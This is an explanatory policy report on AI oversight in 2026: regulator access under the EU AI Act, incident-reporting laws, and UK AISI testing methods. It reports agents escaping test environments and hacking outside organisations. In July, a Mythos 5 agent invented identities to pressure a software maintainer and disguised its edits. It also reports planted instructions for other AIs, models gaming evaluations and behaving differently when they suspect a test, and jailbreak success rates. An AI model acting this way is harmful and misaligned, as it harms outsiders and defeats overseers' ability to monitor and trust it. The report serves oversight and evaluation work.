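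Tests of a nearly finished model give results that apply to what customers will get, but by then the developer has set a launch date and has little time to fix a serious problem. Outsiders cannot judge how the framework handles this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, complained of a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Both objections are reasonable, although the two critics want opposite things. A secret voluntary scheme could be too weak to protect anyone, or so strong that companies dare not refuse, and the public cannot tell which. VandeHei's report that the administration rejected or pulled back several unreleased models suggests the latter.

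### Access by law

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the power to demand information under Article 91 and to evaluate a model under Article 92. Both powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly among the first companies to face formal demands, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

The AI Office says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office judged insufficient. The Office then sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed on 14 October that requests had gone out about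 security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the recipients.

Under Article 91, a formal request from the European Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

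If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, first. The Commission then sends a request for access that states the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines.

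The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, specifies that the Commission may request API access, source code, model weights and access to the computers that host the model. Officials may inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. They can ask for the same access as the developer's own employees, set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not ruin the tests, and require the developer to switch off logs that would record what they did. The Commission can also send independent experts. Before appointing them, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months and check that they can keep the company's secrets.

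A company that refuses access or gives false information risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

On paper, these powers are much stronger than anything the UK or US institutes have, and they cover nearly every level of access. The partial exception is staff interviews, which neither article mentions, though the Office may start a "structured dialogue" about internal testing and safeguards before it asks for access. But the Commission needs one of the two legal grounds each time, and has to consult and give reasons. So the AI Office can use these powers to investigate particular models, but not to examine every new model routinely before release, which is the main purpose of the voluntary agreements. By mid-October, the known formal steps were requests for information, and nobody had yet seen how a company would respond to a demand for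 its weights.

### Late, partial and missing access

European bodies had the most trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Anthropic announced the first of them in April 2026 and limited the preview to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was not among them. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get access. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

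Anthropic offered ENISA access after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* notes that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. The two sides were still negotiating terms in June when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national security grounds. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days earlier. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, such as the security company Dragos, kept access to the preview, while the order shut ENISA out.

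ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, a Commission spokesman confirmed on the 10th. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts the five months since Anthropic's first announcement with the week or so ENISA waited for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so outsiders cannot tell how much its tests could show.

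Anthropic was not solely responsible for the delay, since the EU had no secure arrangement ready in May and the company could not lawfully have ignored the US order. The episode also does not show that the AI Act failed. ENISA, which is separate from the AI Office, obtained the model by negotiation, and the Commission's power to demand access only became enforceable in August. Still, the US order points to a weakness that a fine cannot fix. If the US forbids a company to give foreigners a model and the EU demands it, the company has to break one side's rules, and an American company would probably obey the US.

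In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute, although it gave comparable American organisations access, the Financial Times reported. It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic had not explained the decision. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

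McBride read too much into one case. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra days earlier and Anthropic's previous Mythos models before that, so Mythos 5.1 looks more like an exception than a new policy. But the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex was right that an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". Anthropic did not have to give the institute the model or a reason for withholding it, and the British government's public response was that the two continued to work closely together.

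### Models used only inside companies

Developers often use a new model internally before they sell it, and at this stage outside bodies have weaker means of getting access to models and learning of incidents. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour safety review before it let Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent within the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. An outside body that sees only launch-ready models would begin its work after this period.

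The AI Act may not cover these models. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their developer places them on the market. Some lawyers argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over the summer's test breaches. If a model falls outside the definition, the Commission cannot demand access to it under Article 92 or fine anyone for refusing.

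The Office could reasonably reply that a company with advanced models on the market must assess and reduce the risks from those models, and that a test environment that fails to contain them is relevant to whether it does so competently. This argument works for tests of released models but is much weaker for tests of models the company has never sold. The models that escaped at OpenAI included an unreleased experimental one.

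Voluntary access sometimes works better. NIST's centre has evaluated leading models before their release, which the AI Office could struggle to do using its legal powers, but the companies decide which models to show. California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets, but the state gets no access to check them.

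### Duties to report incidents

An overseer that cannot watch a model directly depends on the developer to report incidents. The main laws and the federal bill compare as follows.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What developers must report | To whom and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay". The code sets 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
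| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents: mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls | The Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
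| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Serious safety incidents | No duty unless Congress passes it |

The deadlines are hard to compare because they run from different events. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened or has good reason to believe that one has. Under the EU code, the period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

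The EU code also lets companies report an incident before they know much about it. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The company must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving it. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, a principle meant to make companies less afraid to send one. It also explains that developers have to keep records in advance because they may already have overwritten the evidence by the time they notice an incident.

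The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for firms that build products on somebody else's model, so the AI Office does not have to rely on developers alone. The US has no federal equivalent of the EU duty, but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a presidential task force is building a reporting system and warned companies in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification".

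### What the duties would have caught in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety tests. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later found that the agents had also got into other services, and ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) noted that the breach affected more organisations than the company had first reported.

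An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models had reached the internet during tests that were meant to be closed. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. During another test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an unnamed company's service and made unauthorised changes. Irregular, the outside firm involved in that test, had mistakenly left the model with internet access. Nolan reports that Irregular called this the same kind of mistake as Anthropic's and stressed that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment.

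The EU code's five-day rule fits these cases best, because it specifically mentions cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, so each would have had to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model had seriously breached another organisation. The follow-up reports would have been useful too, since OpenAI's first count of those affected was too low. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 and is bound only by the Act's general duty. The Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as deaths, disrupted infrastructure and serious damage to property, and does not list cybersecurity breaches separately. Meta could therefore argue that unauthorised changes to one company's service were not serious enough to report. All three companies could also try to claim the research exemption.

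California's law would probably have covered less. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from these breaches, which rules out most of its categories. OpenAI's case might count as a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if it also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would be the first to judge that. Anthropic's and Meta's models mostly used connections that people had left open by mistake. New York's law was not yet in force, and its similar definition would have raised the same difficulties.

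None of these duties clearly covers the most useful warning, the alert that OpenAI received on 27 June. Its staff then knew that agents were moving through a network in ways they should not, but did not know of any harm to an outsider. The EU code classes such an event as a near miss, and covers data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident. A duty to report near misses separately would have given the AI Office notice weeks before the Hugging Face breach. It would also produce many unimportant reports, and the Office's staff would have to pick out the few that mattered. Aviation regulators have long accepted that extra work because minor failures often come before major ones. The OpenAI case is a good reason to require such reports for escapes from test environments, which are still rare enough for regulators to read about individually.

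The Meta case exposes another gap in the EU and state laws. They require developers to report incidents, but in this case an outside evaluator made the mistake. Government testers can make similar mistakes, and in July models being tested at the UK institute took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. An evaluator may be the first to know that a model has escaped, but these laws do not require the evaluator to tell the authorities.

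## Testing models

Testers with access to a model usually start from a worry too vague to measure, such as that AI will help criminals break into computer networks. They have to turn it into tasks that a model can pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a good deal about how it does this, including an account of its test that went wrong in July 2026.

### From a harm to a score

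AISI's hardest test of hacking ability is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It is meant to show whether a model could carry out an attack without human help. A real attacker has to find a weakness, get in, move from one machine to the next and reach whatever is worth stealing. Testers can check these skills separately with capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must retrieve a protected piece of data (the flag). To test whether a model can combine the skills, they use a cyber range, a simulated network that takes many steps to break into.

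Testers need both because models often master the parts of a job before the whole. In biology, for example, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes models that learned to find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but still failed to put them in the right order. The report summarises the institute's first two years of testing.

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find, and its defences followed many recommended practices.

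Testers need to know how well people do on a task to interpret a model's score. For its hacking tasks, AISI asks experts to estimate how long each would take a human, and sorts the tasks into four levels of difficulty. Apprentice-level tasks suit somebody with less than a year's experience, and expert-level tasks typically need more than ten years. In biology and chemistry, the institute measured the baseline directly by giving people with PhDs, or similar experience, the same open-ended questions as the models. These experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025, the best models scored about 61% in biology, which is 60% above the expert baseline.

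The next step is elicitation, which means bringing out everything the model can do. Testers switch off safeguards, provide tools and build a scaffold, software that lets the model plan, act and look at the results over many steps. The scaffold can matter as much as the model. AISI found that the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised success on a well-known software engineering test by almost 40% compared with a simple scaffold. Testers who put little work into elicitation will underestimate what a determined attacker could get from the same model.

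Grading a cyber range is fairly easy because the model either reaches the target or doesn't, and testers can give partial credit for the steps on the way. Essays and laboratory plans need a human expert or a second model as the judge, and somebody has to check the second model's marks against human ones. Zero Energy produced these results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
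|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Cyber safeguards were switched off throughout, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what members of the public can get them to do.

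Finally, AISI shares its findings with national security bodies, foreign partners and the developer, which can use them to strengthen its safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The public gets a summary without the details of high-risk tasks. For Zero Energy, AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences.

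The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, shortly before the model's launch. That was enough time because the test range was ready. If the model had had a dangerous ability that no existing test covered, the institute would not have had time to build a new test.

### How much a score can tell

Suppose a model solves 50 out of 100 hacking tasks. If the tasks are an independent sample of all the tasks that testers care about, the 95% margin of error is

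1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.5 and n = 100, this comes to 0.098, or about 10 percentage points. The model's true success rate could reasonably be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A rival that scores 55% on a similar test may be no better. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and good tasks are slow to write.

A safeguard may still fail in use even if it blocks every attempt in a test. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a forbidden answer and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^300. This chance is about 5% when p is 0.01, so the result is still compatible with a safeguard that fails once in every hundred attempts. At that rate, about 100 of 10,000 similar requests would get through. Real attackers also look for weak points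 and share what works, rather than choosing requests at random. By December 2025, AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

Both calculations assume that the results are independent. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model, which is a good way to measure how reliably the model does that task. But if a model always solves some tasks and always fails others, running ten tasks ten times each produces 100 results but only ten independent pieces of information about its general hacking ability. The margin of error would then be roughly 30 points, not 10.

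GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in all 12 test runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of doing this, so the test is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can usually break into this network. But all 12 runs used the same network, so they provide only one example for judging how the model would do against others.

### What the UK institute has found

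The Trends Report covered more than 30 systems and gives a baseline for what came later.

| Test | Early result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks solved | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Length of hacking tasks that models could do alone, in human working time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Software tasks that take a person more than an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved |
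| Tests of skills a model would need to copy itself | 5% passed (2023) | 60% passed |

In 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete an expert-level hacking task. The length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. Safeguards were also improving, but unevenly. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get around one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier.

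These figures describe performance on tasks that AISI chose, and it warned that they do not capture everything that determines real-world harm. It also acknowledged that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

Progress in 2026 was faster. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the institute's ranges. By then, AISI says, the doubling time for hacking tasks had shrunk to a few months. By December, two models could reliably break into a network with much stronger defences and no planted way in.

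The institute spent five months on Zero Energy, a range that models beat the first time they tried it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A test that the best models always pass can no longer be used to compare them. If models also beat the next range on their first try, the institute will be able to say that the newest models exceed its tests, but not by how much.

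### American assessments of Chinese models

The US centre at NIST also tests foreign models, and its remit includes judging how far China's developers are behind America's. Open-weight models suit this work because the testers don't need an agreement with the developer.

In September 2025 the centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. In security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared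 with 8% for the American models.

The result about planted instructions matters most to businesses that might use the model, because a stranger could hijack their software this way. The 94% figure matters less than it seems to, because anyone with the weights of an open model can train its safeguards away. Even a score of 8% would not have protected the public for long. For open models, it is more important to know what they can do without safeguards.

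The UK institute, AISI, measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. NIST has since listed its own assessment of GLM-5.2 as completed. AISI and NIST also jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

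A lag measured in months is easier for ministers to use than a benchmark score, because it suggests how long defenders have to prepare. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model could match its hacking ability between January and April 2027, and no developer could withdraw that model. These dates are rough because they are extrapolated from two models on one set of tasks.

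### Small budgets and cheating

The amount of computing that testers allow can change a result as much as the choice of model. Most published tests cap the number of tokens a model may use, and many allow only one answer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tried much higher caps on seven benchmarks in hacking, software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. On the five benchmarks outside hacking, they allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. Models could summarise their earlier work in order to continue, and could submit new answers when the first was wrong.

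Larger budgets substantially raised scores in hacking, mathematics and several other fields. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. A fixed budget cap can therefore hide more of a newer model's ability than an older one's. An official who compared capped scores from year to year would underestimate the rate of progress.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish a curve of performance against computing used, rather than a single score. If the curve is still rising at the cap on computing, the testers have found only a minimum for the model's ability. The case for this is strong, especially for hacking, because breaking into Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, well within the means of a small criminal group. Tests with low budgets are still useful for showing what a person with little money could do.

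The experiment could overstate the models' ability in other fields because, in the hacking tests and in half of the other trials, the models learned whether each answer was correct. A hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, but somebody with a flawed plan for growing a virus might not find out for weeks.

Cheating, by contrast, makes a model look more capable than it is. A model might find a published solution instead of working one out, or satisfy the automatic grader without doing what the task required. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and NIST has covered the problem on its centre's research blog. Testers catch cheating mainly by reading transcripts, the records of everything the model wrote and did. Transcripts can run to millions of words, so testers increasingly use other models to find the passages worth reading.

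In hacking tests, it can be hard to separate cheating from skill. A model that ignores the weakness the testers planted and uses one they overlooked has failed the exercise, but it has done what a real attacker would do. Zero Energy partly avoids this difficulty because it has no intended route of attack. A model that looks up the test's answers has cheated, because no such answers exist for a company's real network.

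### Measuring how much a model helps people

Tests of a model working alone predict some harms poorly. A chatbot may give excellent advice about laboratory work that a beginner can't follow, because the hard part is the manual skill. Uplift studies address this by testing people. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give them the same task. One group can use only the internet, while the other can also use the model. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift.

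Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills and then have to argue that the result carries over. They also need many volunteers. Suppose 20% of beginners would succeed at the task without the model and 30% with it. A study needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 40 in each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 points, nearly twice the effect. A small study that finds "no significant uplift" may therefore have missed a dangerous uplift. Recruiting and training hundreds of people for laboratory work also takes so long that developers may have replaced the model before the study ends.

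AISI uses uplift studies, but by the end of 2025 it had published few of their results and more about cheaper substitutes. Scientists had shown that some experimental plans written by models worked in a real laboratory, and the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot failed experiments. These results make uplift more likely but don't measure it.

The US centre is trying to settle how such studies should be done. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence. Shared methods would let researchers combine small studies that are too weak to be conclusive on their own.

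### The unauthorised actions of July 2026

In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By July 2026, at least one model had shown such behaviour in the institute's tests.

The institute compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. The testers gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. Both choices were normal for the institute's cyber tests at the time.

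On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the test started reading the agent's records, and they found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real, public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff declared a security incident, ended every run and isolated the machines, all within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised activity had been going on since 25 July.

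A review of all 122 runs found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Most of the actions were part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. It researched the people who maintained the software project and invented several online identities to pressure one of them to accept its code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

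The agent also sent real people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. It left hidden instructions for other AI systems to pick up. It offered in public posts to work with other agents attempting the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

None of the most serious attempts succeeded. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of a file opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was careful.

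Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected. This figure does not show the model's general rate of misbehaviour, because the runs all used one unusual challenge and were not independent, since some agents built on what others had left.

The institute found several causes. The agents were pursuing their goal on a very hard task, and nobody had told them not to deceive people or attack outside systems. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. It had also judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

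AISI correctly stressed that no agent had escaped from its test environment, which distinguishes the case from OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face the same month. But this does little to excuse the institute. The agents did not need to escape, because the testers had given them a connection to the outside world and then failed to monitor how they used it. In Anthropic's four incidents, by contrast, the testers had told the models that they had no internet access.

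The institute told GitHub, the platform that hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left. It published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert, and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had made three changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The changes were as follows:

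- Testers must justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in cyber tests, and finer controls limit what the model can reach.
- Monitoring follows each test as it runs, and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that it can solve the task by the intended route.

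The first change may make results less realistic, because real attackers have the internet and a model tested without it may do worse than it would in their hands. To correct for this, the institute will have to copy more of the outside world into its ranges.

Past incidents are also hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases like these and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth. It then widened the search to 481 million. The UK institute has also been reviewing its own earlier tests. Until that review is finished, the December 2025 statement that nothing had gone wrong means only that nobody had noticed a problem.

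### Models that suspect a test

During the July incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. They took the agent's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person, and let the agent continue in an offline simulation. In separate trials, they asked it directly whether an attack would be acceptable.

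After about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 pieces of evidence. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The researchers think the model engaged in something like motivated reasoning, making bad arguments that its targets were not real. For example, it often treated a file meant for AI coding assistants as proof that the maintainer was an AI.

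Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do real harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models. Even so, it is a serious problem for any evaluation that only asks a model what it would do. Testers have to give the model a long, difficult task and watch what it does.

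Watching works less well when the model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the researchers think this may be partly because it guessed it was being tested. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported, based on its tests of models before release, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. Suspicion of being tested also seems to be growing, since Järviniemi and colleagues found more of it in Anthropic's newer models than in its older ones.

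When a model behaves well but suspects it is being tested, the test cannot show whether it would behave well otherwise. Bad behaviour is more informative. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that testers should count an attack as important evidence even if the model first correctly said "this is a simulation" and so arguably did nothing wrong, because models sometimes believe they are in a simulation when they are not. Mythos 5 made that mistake in July while interacting with real people.

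When a model suspects it is being tested, tests of its ability are distorted less than tests of its behaviour, unless it does badly on purpose. By the end of 2025 AISI had found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but had no evidence that they did it unprompted. Testers can still learn a lot about a model's abilities from its best performance, but they are much less able to predict how it will act when it believes nobody is checking.

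### What regulators without laboratories do

Few regulators could build a cyber range or run a laboratory study, so they mostly rely on developers to test their own models and send in the results. The EU's code of practice works this way, but also has developers bring in outside evaluators in many cases. The AI Office can send its own experts if it doubts the results. California's emergency services office has only the developers' summaries. In the UK, regulators focus on how organisations use AI in particular settings and leave testing the underlying models to the institute.

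A regulator can also use results from another country's institute, within limits. The UK institute keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret, for good reason, so a foreign official can't repeat the test or check whether it suits their decision. The results may also arrive after the model is on sale, or cover a version with different safeguards.

Officials who depend on a developer's report can still check it for common faults. Suppose a company reports that its new model solved 12% of a set of hacking tasks, well below the level the company considers dangerous. An official could ask how many different tasks there were, and whether the score was still rising when the test reached its computing limit. If the company tested the public version with its safeguards on, the score may be low mostly because the model refused tasks. The official could also ask for a sample of transcripts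 and have an outside expert read them. These checks don't require a laboratory, but someone on staff must be able to judge the company's answers.

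## Standards, audits and deciding what risk is acceptable

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though the model had broken into the UK institute's hardest test network on every attempt. That result did not show how many criminals would get past the model's safeguards, or how much it would help people who defend networks. Knowing both would still not settle how much danger the public should accept in exchange for a better model.

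Somebody therefore has to set a limit on risk, and somebody has to judge whether a model stays within it. The main arrangements give these jobs to different people.

| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | Who judges whether a model or product is within it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's safety framework | The developer | The developer |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Legislators in general terms, standards bodies in detail | Usually the provider, sometimes a certification company |
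| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The developer | The developer at first, then the AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Congress | For the biggest developers, a licensed private verifier |
| Standards body planned by three AI companies | The industry | Not yet settled |

### Limits that developers set for themselves

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a set of written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from their own models. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company is supposed to add specified safeguards before it releases the model, or sometimes before its own staff use it. The company's managers decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

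The developer knows its model better than anyone else, so its own judgment of acceptable risk is a sensible place to start. But it also has a large financial stake in that judgment and can change the rules it sets. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold is often right, since companies wrote the early ones before anyone knew much about these dangers. However, outsiders have trouble telling whether a revision corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment.

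Some critics think Anthropic has retreated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reviews complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including that the third version of the company's framework dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a careful company that stops alone may lose its lead to a careless one. But a limit that changes whenever competitors get close gives the public little protection, which is the main reason for someone outside the company to set it.

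Developers can also be wrong about their own safeguards. A commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic had to revise an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse because it had missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous material.

### The EU's standards for high-risk systems

Under the EU AI Act, legislators set the limit for high-risk systems, but only in general terms. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges or what they should accept. Other articles call for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and for training data that is as free of errors as possible. The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards organisations write at the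 Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

Before the small firm from the earlier example can sell its software for ranking job applicants, it must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment software, the firm does this check itself. It reviews its quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration that the software complies, attaches the CE mark and registers the product in an EU database. No outsider has to look at the software before it goes on sale, although national authorities can inspect it afterwards.

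Fewer systems need an outside check before sale. Notified bodies, which are mostly private certification companies that a national authority has approved to assess products, do these checks. AI in a medical device or a machine goes through a notified body if product safety law already requires one. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need one, and their providers can usually assess themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards. If a standard is missing, a notified body may have to do the assessment instead, and what is checked can also change.

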